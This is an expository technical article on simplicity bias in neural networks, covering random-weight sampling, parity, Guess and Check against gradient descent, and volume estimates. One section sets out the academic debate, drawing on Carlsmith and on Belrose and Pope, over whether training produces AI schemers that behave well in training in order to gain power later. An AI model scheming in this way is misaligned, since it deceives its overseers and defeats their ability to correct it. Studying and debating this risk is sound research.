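The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. This second formula is an approximation that they tested on examples, while the first is a theorem. The outputs of any function of the Boolean network can be listed in 128 bits, and a program that describes the network may well be longer. The theorem is therefore useful here only if we treat the network's code as already known and count only the additional bits. "Simple" then means simple to describe for someone who has the network, which is another case of the information vantage point that Ebtekar and colleagues describe.

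Dingle and colleagues found that the approximation worked well for several unrelated systems, including RNA folding and a model of financial trading. It failed for a map built from a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, where some outputs were far more common than others but the common ones were not especially simple. A map with a long description has a large constant c, so it can make any output common, however complicated. When the researchers replaced the matrix with one that has a short description, the common outputs were simple. Network architectures usually have short descriptions, so they are more like the second matrix.

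The theorem does not show that any function is common. A lookup table with one parameter bit for each of the 128 outputs also satisfies the bound, even though every function has a share of exactly 2^-128. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the argument predicts which functions a biased network favours but does not prove that the network is biased; the evidence for bias comes from the sampling.

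### Parity: a simple function that random weights almost never compute

The bound also allows simple functions to be rare, even though common ones must be simple. In the two-weight model, 64x is no more complicated than 6x in any ordinary sense, yet it has an eighth of the volume.

Parity, a more important example, returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 if it is even. A program for it takes one line, but flipping any input bit changes the answer. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019) that random networks are rarely this sensitive to their inputs. They considered very wide ReLU networks with n binary inputs and Gaussian weights, and asked how many input bits must be flipped to change the output.

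| Function | Fewest flips, on average | Random flips, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn uniformly from all functions | 1 | 2 |
| Random ReLU network, n inputs | at least √(n / (2π ln n)) | about n/3 |
| Random ReLU network, 10,000 inputs | at least 13 | about 3,300 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 |

The n/3 figure comes from simulations, while the theorem establishes only that the number of flips grows in proportion to n. De Palma and colleagues give a rough explanation. The network's last unit computes a value whose sign determines the answer. Flipping one input bit typically changes this value by at most 2/√n of its usual size, or 2% when n is 10,000. Random changes partly cancel, so h of them add up to about √h times one change. It therefore takes about n/4 flips before the total change is as large as the value itself and the sign is likely to change.

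To compute parity, a network's output would have to change sign whenever any one input bit flipped. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of parity falls exponentially as the number of inputs grows. Random ReLU networks therefore tend to compute a particular kind of simple function, one whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly. Solomonoff's universal prior would give parity a high probability because a short program can compute it, so the two priors can assign very different probabilities to the same function.

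Simple but rare outputs also occur outside neural networks. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes having many such outputs as typical of maps with a simplicity bias, and as one way these maps differ from the universal computer in the coding theorem. It adds that there is still no full account of which systems have the bias.

### Offsetting the growth in the number of functions

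Making each simple function more likely than each complex one is not enough for a learner, because there are so many more complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K roughly doubles with every additional bit. Suppose the probability of a single function is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. The chance of drawing some function of complexity K is then proportional to

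2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

The table compares complexities of 20 and 120 bits.

| α | One 20-bit function against one 120-bit function | All 20-bit functions against all 120-bit functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | equally likely | 2^100 times less likely |
| 0.8 | 2^80 times more likely | 2^20 times less likely |
| 1 | 2^100 times more likely | equally likely |

With α = 0.8, a given 20-bit function is about 10^24 times as likely as a given 120-bit one, but there are so many more 120-bit functions that a random draw is still about a million times more likely to produce one of them. The bias offsets this growth in the number of functions only when α is close to 1.

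Zipf's law corresponds to α = 1 if functions rank in order of their complexity. Under this law, the functions with ranks between 2^k and 2^(k+1) have a total probability of about 1/128, whatever k is. The million or so most common functions cover 20 of these ranges, so they account for about 16% of all draws. Uniform sampling over functions would find one of them only once in 2^108 draws.

Under the same law, half of the draws give functions ranked beyond about the first 10^19, so random weights do not always produce a very simple function. But simple functions are drawn far more often than their small number would suggest, which makes them likely enough to dominate once training data have ruled out most of the alternatives.

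### Ordered and chaotic networks

The ReLU experiment could not show that the simplicity bias causes good generalization, because changing the weight distribution hardly changes the bias. Some other property of the network may have been responsible. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) describes a way to adjust the bias.

They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 units and replaced the ReLU with tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They drew the weights 100 million times from a Gaussian, varying its standard deviation, σw, from 1 to 8.

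When the weights are small, a slight difference between two inputs stays small or shrinks as it passes through the layers, so similar inputs get similar outputs. Physicists call this the ordered regime. When the weights are large, the network is in the chaotic regime. Each layer amplifies the difference, so after ten layers, two inputs that differ in a single bit may give unrelated outputs. A ReLU network avoids this because doubling all the weights and thresholds in its first layer just doubles that layer's outputs. If the thresholds are zero, doubling the weights alone in any layer has the same effect and leaves the sign of the network's output unchanged.

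At σw = 1, the tanh network had about the same bias as the ReLU network, and its draws were spread almost evenly over all levels of complexity. At σw = 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. But the average function has a probability of 2^-128, so each of the simplest had a probability of only about 3 × 10^-14, and 100 million draws would be very unlikely to include any particular one. Almost all the draws gave complex functions, much as in the table's α = 0.8 row.

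To see how this affects learning, they trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They used a version of gradient descent that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong, and repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points. For comparison, they included a learner that picks uniformly at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data.

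- **The unbiased learner** did no better than chance, as the counting argument for the function on nineteen numbers would predict.
- **The network with σw = 1** made far fewer errors than the chaotic one when the target was simple. The function it found most often was typically simpler than the target.
- **The network with σw = 8** tended to find functions more complex than the target.

The gap between the two networks narrowed for more complex targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. The bias helps only when the target is simple, so the results are consistent with the no free lunch theorems.

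In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. The unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to the limit. The error of the network with σw = 1 hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity, because the network seldom produced the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. A strong enough bias therefore has much the same effect as removing the complex functions, without requiring anyone to know the right limit.

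To check whether larger starting weights harm training in some other way, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without training a network. For each complexity K, they multiplied the share of random draws at that complexity by (1 − ε)^m, where m is the number of training examples and ε is the error rate of the best functions they found at that complexity. The second factor is roughly the chance that such a function fits all the training data. The products matched the main trends in the complexity of trained networks for both σw = 1 and σw = 8, so most of the difference between the two networks was already present in the random draws.

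The pattern also appeared in networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs. Larger starting weights and more layers led to more errors on new images and shifted random draws towards more complicated labellings. Mingard and colleagues could not measure all the quantities in their prediction for these networks, so they showed only that the two changes occur together. They also could not find a way to make the bias much stronger than at σw = 1. They suspect that a much stronger bias would make complex functions hard to learn.

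### Which designs favour simple functions

If the choice between ReLU and tanh matters this much, a simplicity bias cannot be a general property of neural networks. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared many network designs by drawing random weights, mostly from a uniform distribution, and plotting each network's output over a square of inputs. They measured each plot's complexity in several ways, including how much fine detail it had and how well it compressed.

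Nearly every random ReLU network produced a smooth, simple picture, even with six layers and weights ten times their usual size. Close relatives of the ReLU behaved almost the same way. With tanh, sine or Gaussian-shaped units, the pictures became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers increased. These results agree with those of Mingard and colleagues, although the inputs here were continuous.

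Other components also changed the preferred complexity. Residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, reduced it to some of the lowest levels for every kind of unit. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised the preferred complexity. Widening layers had no effect, which supports the expectation that the bias does not depend on the number of parameters.

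Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward coarse or fine detail, whose parameters were the strengths and positions of sine waves of every frequency. Random parameters gave pictures that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could fit this network to training data, but it was "practically useless" for predicting anything else. Drawing parameters at random therefore gives an Occam prior over functions only if the architecture's parameter-function map is biased toward simple functions.

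A preference for simple functions can also hurt performance. In one task, the network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and must decide whether their sum, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the correct answer changes as the sum increases. Teney and colleagues tried M = 10, 7 and 4. A ReLU network could learn the training examples in all three versions but generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with other units solved all three after the researchers adjusted a scaling factor to raise the preferred complexity. Others failed at every setting, so the right level of complexity helps but is not sufficient.

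The effect also appears in language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) with GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, using new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were relatively simple. They were even simpler with ReLUs and more complex with tanh or sine units.

In their view, ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization are popular because researchers tried many designs and kept the ones that worked on real data, and most real data has simple patterns. If so, part of the Occam prior that a modern network has with random weights comes from decades of human trial and error.

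### Patternless weights, simple functions

These results are consistent with the counting bound on parameter sets. If the Boolean ReLU network stores each of its 2,001 parameters in 32 bits, as a fraction of the permitted range, a parameter set has 64,032 bits. Fewer than one uniform draw in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. Almost all the parameter sets that produce the most common functions are patternless.

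But 128 bits are enough to specify any function on seven binary inputs, so knowing which function a network computes still leaves, on average, at least 63,904 bits of its parameter set undetermined. These bits are like the padding after the end marker in the example from Buzaglo and colleagues. Small changes to the weights usually don't change any of the 128 outputs, and a hidden unit whose sum is negative for every input contributes nothing, whatever its exact incoming weights.

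Simple functions are common only when they leave more bits free than complex functions do; having many spare bits is not enough. If we add 63,904 unused bits to the lookup table with 128 parameter bits, it has as much redundancy as the network, but every function still has probability 2^-128. The Boolean experiments show that simple functions do leave more bits free in ReLU networks and in tanh networks with moderate weights.

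The counting bound even helps to explain why random draws rarely produce functions like parity. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the upper bound on P(f) come from unusually simple inputs. For a network, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A function f with share P(f) has 2^N × P(f) parameter sets. We can identify any one of them by describing f and then giving its number in the list, which takes N − log2(1/P(f)) bits.
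2. A parameter set that computes f therefore has an algorithmic entropy of at most K(f) + N − log2(1/P(f)), plus a constant.
3. If P(f) is smaller than 2^(−K(f)) by a factor of 2^k, this is N − k plus the constant. Every parameter set that computes f can then be compressed by about k bits.
4. Only about one parameter set in 2^k can be compressed that much. All functions this far below the bound therefore share a volume of about 2^-k, up to a constant factor.

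Parity fits this description. An engineer could build it with a very regular parameter set, using hidden units that all sum the inputs with equal weights and differ only in their thresholds. If parity is 40 bits below the bound, it and all other functions at least that far below together come up about once in a trillion draws, up to a constant factor. A search over short programs that output weights could find such a function, but random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

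Simple parameter sets are therefore as rare as the counting bound implies, but a learner may not need to search for them. If the architecture is biased toward simple functions, a learner that draws parameters uniformly may still favour those functions. Finding out whether the functions that also fit real training data are accurate on new cases requires sampling networks on data.

### Counting goals instead of functions

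The choice of what to count also matters in a dispute about whether trained AI systems will scheme, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument that training should be more likely to produce a schemer, because schemers can earn high reward with a great variety of goals, while other systems need fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 is wrong on most of the others, but real networks do generalize to new sums. They blame the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely, since the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities.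 In the Boolean network, for example, the most common function is about 10^36 times less likely if one treats all functions as equally likely than if one treats all parameter sets as equally likely.

Some critics agreed that the strict argument is weak but thought it counted the wrong things, and suggested counting algorithms of a fixed size instead. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways to become a schemer make the possibility worth taking seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that the same could once have been said about overfitting. One reply was that networks avoid overfitting because researchers spent years finding designs that do, and nobody has yet done this for scheming. The findings of Teney and colleagues give that reply some support. A simplicity bias could favour either side. A schemer's goal can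 be very simple, since almost any goal would do, but scheming also requires a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, and Belrose and Pope expect networks to be biased against that. A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, states that the argument applies only if there is no strong reason to expect the less numerous outcome. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, is more dismissive and compares such arguments to creationist calculations that working proteins could never arise by chance. The Boolean experiments support the objection to counting goals as if they were equally likely, but they do not show that schemers are rare. Showing that would require an estimate of how much of the relevant parameter space schemers fill and how training moves through it, which neither side provides.

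## Guess and Check against gradient descent on small image tasks

Networks with random weights often compute simple functions, but a learner needs a function that fits its training data and is accurate on new cases. On small image tasks, randomly drawn networks that fit the training data are much more accurate than chance on new images. In most direct comparisons, they are clearly less accurate than networks trained by gradient descent, and researchers disagree about whether more training data closes the gap.

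### The volume hypothesis

A network with thousands of weights can fit a few dozen training images with an enormous number of different parameter settings. The volume hypothesis is that settings that generalize well fill most of the volume of those that fit. If this is true, gradient descent finds good networks mainly because most settings that fit the images also generalize well, and any bias from its path through parameter space is secondary.

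Guess and Check tests this directly because every network it returns is a random draw from the volume of fits. The average test accuracy of many such networks estimates the average over the whole volume. Suppose that 90% of the volume has a test accuracy of 95% and the rest has 50%. The networks from Guess and Check would then average about 90.5%, regardless of where gradient descent would end up.

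Most experiments judge whether a typical fit does "well" by comparing it with a network trained by gradient descent, since a fit may be far better than chance and still worse than a trained network. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, add that the hypothesis must also take into account the function to be learned, because accuracy on new cases depends on that function as well as on the network and its training data. They therefore treat a large volume of good fits as a consequence of simplicity bias in the parameter-function map, not as a separate explanation.

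### Benchmarks that random guessing solved

In the 1990s, several research groups proposed methods for training recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry information forward as they go. It was hard to train a network to remember an early element until much later. Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996), in *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, tried what amounts to Guess and Check. It solved many of the problems in earlier papers faster than the methods those papers proposed.

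One of the problems was parity, which random feedforward ReLU networks almost never compute. A recurrent network can solve parity with very few weights, because it reuses them at every step and only has to switch between two states whenever it reads a 1. Solutions can therefore fill enough of its small parameter space for random draws to find one.

In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber concluded that the field needed harder tests, and demonstrated their own network on a problem that random search could not solve quickly. Uniform search works where solutions are dense, and their density depends on both the task and the architecture.

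### Telling two kinds of image apart

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) revived the method to test the volume hypothesis. They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, and two classes of images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST (handwritten digits). The training sets had 2 to 32 images. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

This network can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. But Chiang and colleagues found that the guessed networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples.

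However, this match held only between networks with a similar training loss. With two classes, the loss on an image is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. The loss keeps falling as m grows, even after the answer is right. In a ReLU network without thresholds, multiplying one layer's weights by ten can cut the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005 without changing any answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before measuring the loss, then compared networks whose losses fell within the same narrow range.

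In their slides on the paper, Chiang and colleagues say that SGD would do "much much better" without this separation, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. This weakens the case for the volume hypothesis, which is about all the networks that fit the training data. If most of these networks have a high loss, agreement among the low-loss ones describes only a small part of the volume.

### A better starting point for gradient descent

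Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large scores, so the loss becomes tiny soon after the network fits the data, and the updates are then too small to improve the network further. This problem doesn't affect Guess and Check, because the scale of a layer's weights does not change the network's answers.

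Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNet networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that uses smaller starting weights in layers where each unit has more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%. Running SGD on networks that Guess and Check had found improved almost all of them, even though they already fit the training images perfectly.

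An unbiased learner would be right on half of the new images. The typical fit on this task reaches 82.8% accuracy from 16 examples, so the architecture contributes a great deal. But gradient descent makes almost four-fifths fewer errors than the typical fit.

Peleg and Hein also questioned measuring loss by dividing out the size of the weights, because this gives a poor idea of how close an image is to being misclassified, especially when comparing networks of different widths. They instead divided m by its steepest slope at any training or test image, which gives roughly the distance an image would have to move before the network's answer changed. At a fixed level of loss, guessed networks became more accurate with width under the old measure and less accurate under the new one. Because the choice of measure reverses the result, they based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of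 all fits, which does not depend on the measure.

They then varied the width and depth of three kinds of network, using up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images. For each training-set size, they collected 100 fits per method and repeated the experiment with four different sets of images.

| Change to the network | Guess and Check | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | about the same accuracy | more accurate |
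| More layers | less accurate | the same or less accurate |

Adding parameters by widening the networks did not change the chance that a random draw fits the data, and it did not make the guessed networks better. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, because both SGD and guessing did worse with deeper networks, and deeper networks were less likely to fit the data. They do not claim that depth is harmful with larger training sets.

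### Calculating the outcome for 10,000 images

Guess and Check is impractical for much larger tasks. Random guessing between two labels gets all 32 images right about once in 4 billion attempts. With ten labels, it would take about 10^32 attempts. Networks favour some labellings over others, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of images. Chiang and colleagues therefore tested more classes and larger training sets with other methods, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping changes that helped. They acknowledge that these methods, though gradient-free, follow a path through parameter space and so do not measure volume.

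In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a calculation instead of drawing networks at random. As the layers of a network with random Gaussian weights become wider, its outputs on any set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution with a known formula. This limit is called a Gaussian process. The formula also gives the distribution of outputs on new images among networks that match the training data, so they didn't need to find those networks.

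Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to sort MNIST images into odd and even digits, using 10,000 training images. They ran SGD from a million random starting points and recorded the network's answers on 100 test images each time. They also drew a million sets of answers from the Gaussian process. Only 166,751 of the 2^100 possible sets of answers contain three mistakes or fewer, yet the average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The same few dozen sets of answers made up 90% of the probability for both methods.

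The match between SGD and the Gaussian process became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. It became much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, with an error rate of 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Sets of answers that both methods produced accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's draws but only 24.3% of SGD's. Trained networks can therefore perform worse than typical fits as well as better.

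These results support the volume hypothesis on datasets much larger than Guess and Check can handle. But Peleg and Hein, as well as Pakman and colleagues, object that the formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Details of training can also matter more than the difference between the two methods. With another variant of SGD and another loss function, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

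### Measuring volume with molecular dynamics

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, estimated the volume of parameter space that has each combination of training loss and test accuracy in finite networks. They treated the training loss as the energy of a physical system and the weights as its coordinates, then used molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating moving atoms. Their "entropy" is the logarithm of that volume, so it describes a group of parameter sets, unlike algorithmic entropy, which describes a single set.

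Across four machine-learning tasks, the networks that filled most of the volume of parameter space at low training loss generally did as well as or better than trained ones. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) studied small networks trained to separate points on spirals. Among the parameter sets that classified every training point correctly, the most common test accuracy was much higher than that of typical trained networks. In grokking, a network starts to generalize only long after it has fit its training data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that typical parameter sets that fit the data have an even larger advantage over trained networks in this setting. The paper compares gradient training to cooling a liquid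 so fast that it becomes a glass, and suggests that the weights get stuck in a region that generalizes poorly.

### How the Wang-Landau algorithm counts rare networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used more. To test the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to estimate how many states of a system have each energy. They applied it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has exactly 2^N possible parameter sets. They wanted to find g(A, Q), the number of parameter sets with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

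A random walk can measure a group of parameter sets that random draws would almost never find. For example, parameter sets with 20 such weights can be grouped by how many of the weights are +1. One set has all twenty at +1, 20 sets have nineteen, and 184,756 have ten. A uniform draw finds the set with all twenty about once in a million attempts.

Now suppose a walk flips one random weight at a time. It always accepts a move to a smaller group, and it accepts a move from a group of size g to a larger one of size g′ with probability g/g′. From a set with nineteen +1s, it has a 1 in 20 chance of flipping the last −1, and it always accepts that move. From the set with twenty +1s, every flip leads back to nineteen, but the walk accepts only 1 in 20 of these flips on average. In the long run, it therefore spends as much time at twenty as at nineteen. The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring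 groups, so the walk visits all 21 groups equally often.

This walk needs to know the group sizes, which are what the algorithm is supposed to find. Wang-Landau starts with a guess and corrects it during the walk:

1. Set g(A, Q) to 1 for every pair of accuracies, and set a correction factor f to e, or about 2.718. Start an empty tally of visits.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
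3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply g by f for the pair of accuracies where the walk now is, and add one visit to the tally.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tally is nearly flat, for example until the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average number of visits.
6. Replace f with its square root, clear the tally and return to step 2. Stop when f is very close to 1.

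If the estimate for some group is too low, the walk enters that group too often, and each visit raises the estimate. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024), which measured only training error, describes how the early updates "push away" the walk from regions it has already visited, so the walk explores much faster than random drawing. Smaller values of f then make finer corrections. Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f was at most 2^-17, which takes 17 halvings from its starting value of 1.

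Once the estimates have settled, the test accuracy with the largest g among parameter sets that fit all the training images is the one Guess and Check would most likely reach. The algorithm uses the test images only to measure the networks, not to choose a good one.

### Three networks with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues used all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. Their base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units, and 75,958 weights in total. The deeper network has a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights. The wider network has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

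They limited the walk to parameter sets that made at most five mistakes on the training images and had a test accuracy within a range about ten percentage points wide, chosen to contain the peak. They split this range into overlapping parts and ran a separate walk for each part on its own graphics processor, and the walks sometimes exchanged networks. With 300 or 600 images, each walk took between 412 million and 969 million steps, and the slowest run lasted almost 27 days.

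For comparison, they trained the same networks with gradient descent on all the images at once (GD) and with SGD on small batches. The table gives test accuracy in percent, measured at the peak for sampling.

| Training images | Network | MNIST, sampling | MNIST, GD | MNIST, SGD | Fashion, sampling | Fashion, GD | Fashion, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
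| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
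| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient descent is more accurate than sampling in every row. Averaged over the six combinations of network and dataset, its lead falls from 26.8 percentage points with 30 images to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. The peaks also become sharper as the training set grows, meaning that the fits vary less in accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the result as data accumulate.

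The typical fit in this experiment classifies 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance, even though its weights are patternless. If fitting 600 images were as unlikely as guessing all 600 labels, a chance of 1 in 10^600, or about 2^-1993, then by the counting bound fewer than one fit in a million could be compressed by more than 2,020 bits, which is less than 3% of the 75,958 bits in the base network. If fits are more common than that, they are even less compressible.

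### Is the size of the training set the explanation?

The evidence that the gap narrows is strong between 30 and 300 images, where it shrinks in all twelve comparisons. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrinks in eight and grows in four. Some of these changes are small compared with the variation between training runs, which is often four or five points and sometimes more.

The trend also depends on how one measures the gap. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so two methods that both improve will tend to move closer together in percentage points. On MNIST, however, the ratio of their errors rises for all three networks. The typical fit of the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network, so only that dataset shows the trend under both measures.

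The studies differ in more than the amount of data. Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of typical fits fades in wider networks, so network size may matter as well as the number of images.

The studies also sampled different parameter sets. Pakman and colleagues included all those that classify every training image correctly, while Yang and colleagues used those with a low training loss. Chiang and colleagues found that low-loss fits tend to generalize better, so using only these favours sampling. The studies disagree on width. Peleg and Hein saw no benefit from it for guessed networks, but among the binary networks, the wider version beats the base version in five of six cases, by one to two and a half points. Theorems about random sampling in wide and deep networks address the effect of width under more restrictive assumptions.

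I think the measurements by Pakman and colleagues are good evidence that typical fits improve quickly with more data, but not yet that they catch up with gradient training. The calculation by Mingard and colleagues suggests that typical fits can do so given 10,000 images, but only if the formula for infinitely wide networks is accurate enough.

### Large networks and language models

Pakman and colleagues chose binary weights and moderate sizes to make the counting possible, and they say that typical networks with continuous weights may behave differently. Their estimates leave out an overall constant, so they show which fits are most common but not how many uniform draws it would take to find one. None of these experiments measured the typical fit of a large network with continuous weights, or of a large language model.

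For language models, the only evidence about random guessing comes from searches that start at trained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to all the weights of models trained on large amounts of text. They made up to 5,000 variants, tested each on a set of problems, kept the best 50 and had these vote on the answers to new problems. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard methods for models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Some of the gain came from better formatting of answers, not better reasoning, and voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer.

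The share of variants that improved on the original model grew with model size. Guessing therefore became easier in larger models, even though guessing one particular parameter set gets harder as models grow. But the prior in this experiment was a narrow bell curve around weights that gradient descent had already found. Gan and Isola think the chance of guessing a billion-weight language model from scratch is astronomically small.

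They illustrated the difference with a small network that continues simple curves. After they trained it on several kinds of curve, 1,000 slightly altered copies produced many different continuations, some of which closely followed a new straight line. When they made changes of the same size to untrained weights, the predictions barely changed, and none of the 1,000 copies came close to the line.

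## What is proved about random sampling as networks grow

Guess and Check is too slow to run on large networks, but proofs can still establish what it would find. In the linear unit that counts ones, each additional 8-bit weight makes the right parameter set 256 times rarer. When many parameter sets compute the same function, the share that computes the right function may fall more slowly, hold steady or rise. This depends on the architecture and on whether the new parameters make the network wider or deeper.

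### How many examples random sampling needs

Let p be the volume of the target function, meaning the chance that one random draw computes it. Guess and Check stops at the latest when it draws the target, so it needs at most 1/p draws on average. The number of training examples it needs also depends on p:

1. The target fits any training data, so the parameter sets that fit always have a total volume of at least p.
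2. Call a function bad if it is wrong on at least a share ε of new cases. A bad function gets N independently drawn examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Averaged over possible training sets, the bad functions that fit therefore have a total volume of at most (1 − ε)^N.
3. Dividing the second volume by the first shows that the expected share of bad functions among the fits is at most (1 − ε)^N / p.
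4. Since (1 − ε)^N is less than e^(−εN), this share is below δ once N reaches (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If p is 2^-100, about 1,480 examples are enough for a 99% chance of an error rate below 5%, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. With 2,000 examples, the expected share of bad fits is below one in 20 trillion. If p were half as large, 14 more examples would be enough to keep the same guarantee.

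Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar bound by treating the draws as a list of about 1/p candidates, fixed before seeing the data. The number of examples needed to choose safely from such a list grows with the logarithm of its length. Their bound has 3 ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which raises the requirement here to about 1,700 examples.

The bound limits how much data is needed but does not limit the running time. Finding a function with a volume of 2^-100 takes up to 10^30 draws on average, or about 40 trillion years at a billion draws per second.

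The result also depends on drawing parameters at random. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a uniform prior doesn't help a learner that instead picks the most probable parameter set among those that fit the data, because all of them are equally probable. Picking the most probable function, however, would work about as well as drawing at random.

### Logical formulas of any size

For some models, p stays above a fixed level however large they become. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, considers formulas built from AND and OR gates, arranged as a tree with an input or its negation at the end of each branch. The shape of the tree, the gates and the inputs are all random. Let L be the number of gates in the smallest tree that computes the target, and n the number of inputs. Berchenko uses a 1997 theorem by Lefmann and Savický, which gives, for very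 large trees,

p ≥ ¼ · (1/(8n))^(L+1).

The bound depends on the size of the smallest tree that computes the function, not on the size of the random tree. A large tree can compute a simple function because most of it may have no effect. For example, "x AND NOT x" is always false, so combining it with a million-gate branch by AND is also always false. Adding the result to a small formula by OR doesn't change the formula's output.

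Berchenko applies the result to black-and-white images with 784 pixels and a million training examples. He estimates that random trees avoid overfitting if the target needs no more than about 350,000 gates. This estimate leaves out constant factors and covers only better-than-chance accuracy. For an error rate below 5%, the formula for N gives a limit of about 5,700 gates.

### Copying a narrow teacher

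Buzaglo and colleagues prove a weaker result for neural networks. They suppose that a narrow network, the teacher, produces all the labels, and calculate how often a random draw of a wider network, the student, computes the same function. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are two possible labels, and the teacher is right on every input.
- The teacher and the student have the same number of layers.
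- Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. For 4-bit weights, Q is 16.
- A unit whose sum is zero outputs zero, as ReLU and tanh units do.

The proof is easiest to follow for a student with one hidden layer and no thresholds. Suppose there are d₀ inputs, and the teacher has d* hidden units while the student has d. The student computes the same function if its first d* units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of all its other units are zero. This fixes d₀d* incoming weights and all d outgoing weights, so

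p ≥ Q^−(d₀d* + d).

The incoming weights of the other units can take any value, so they act as padding.

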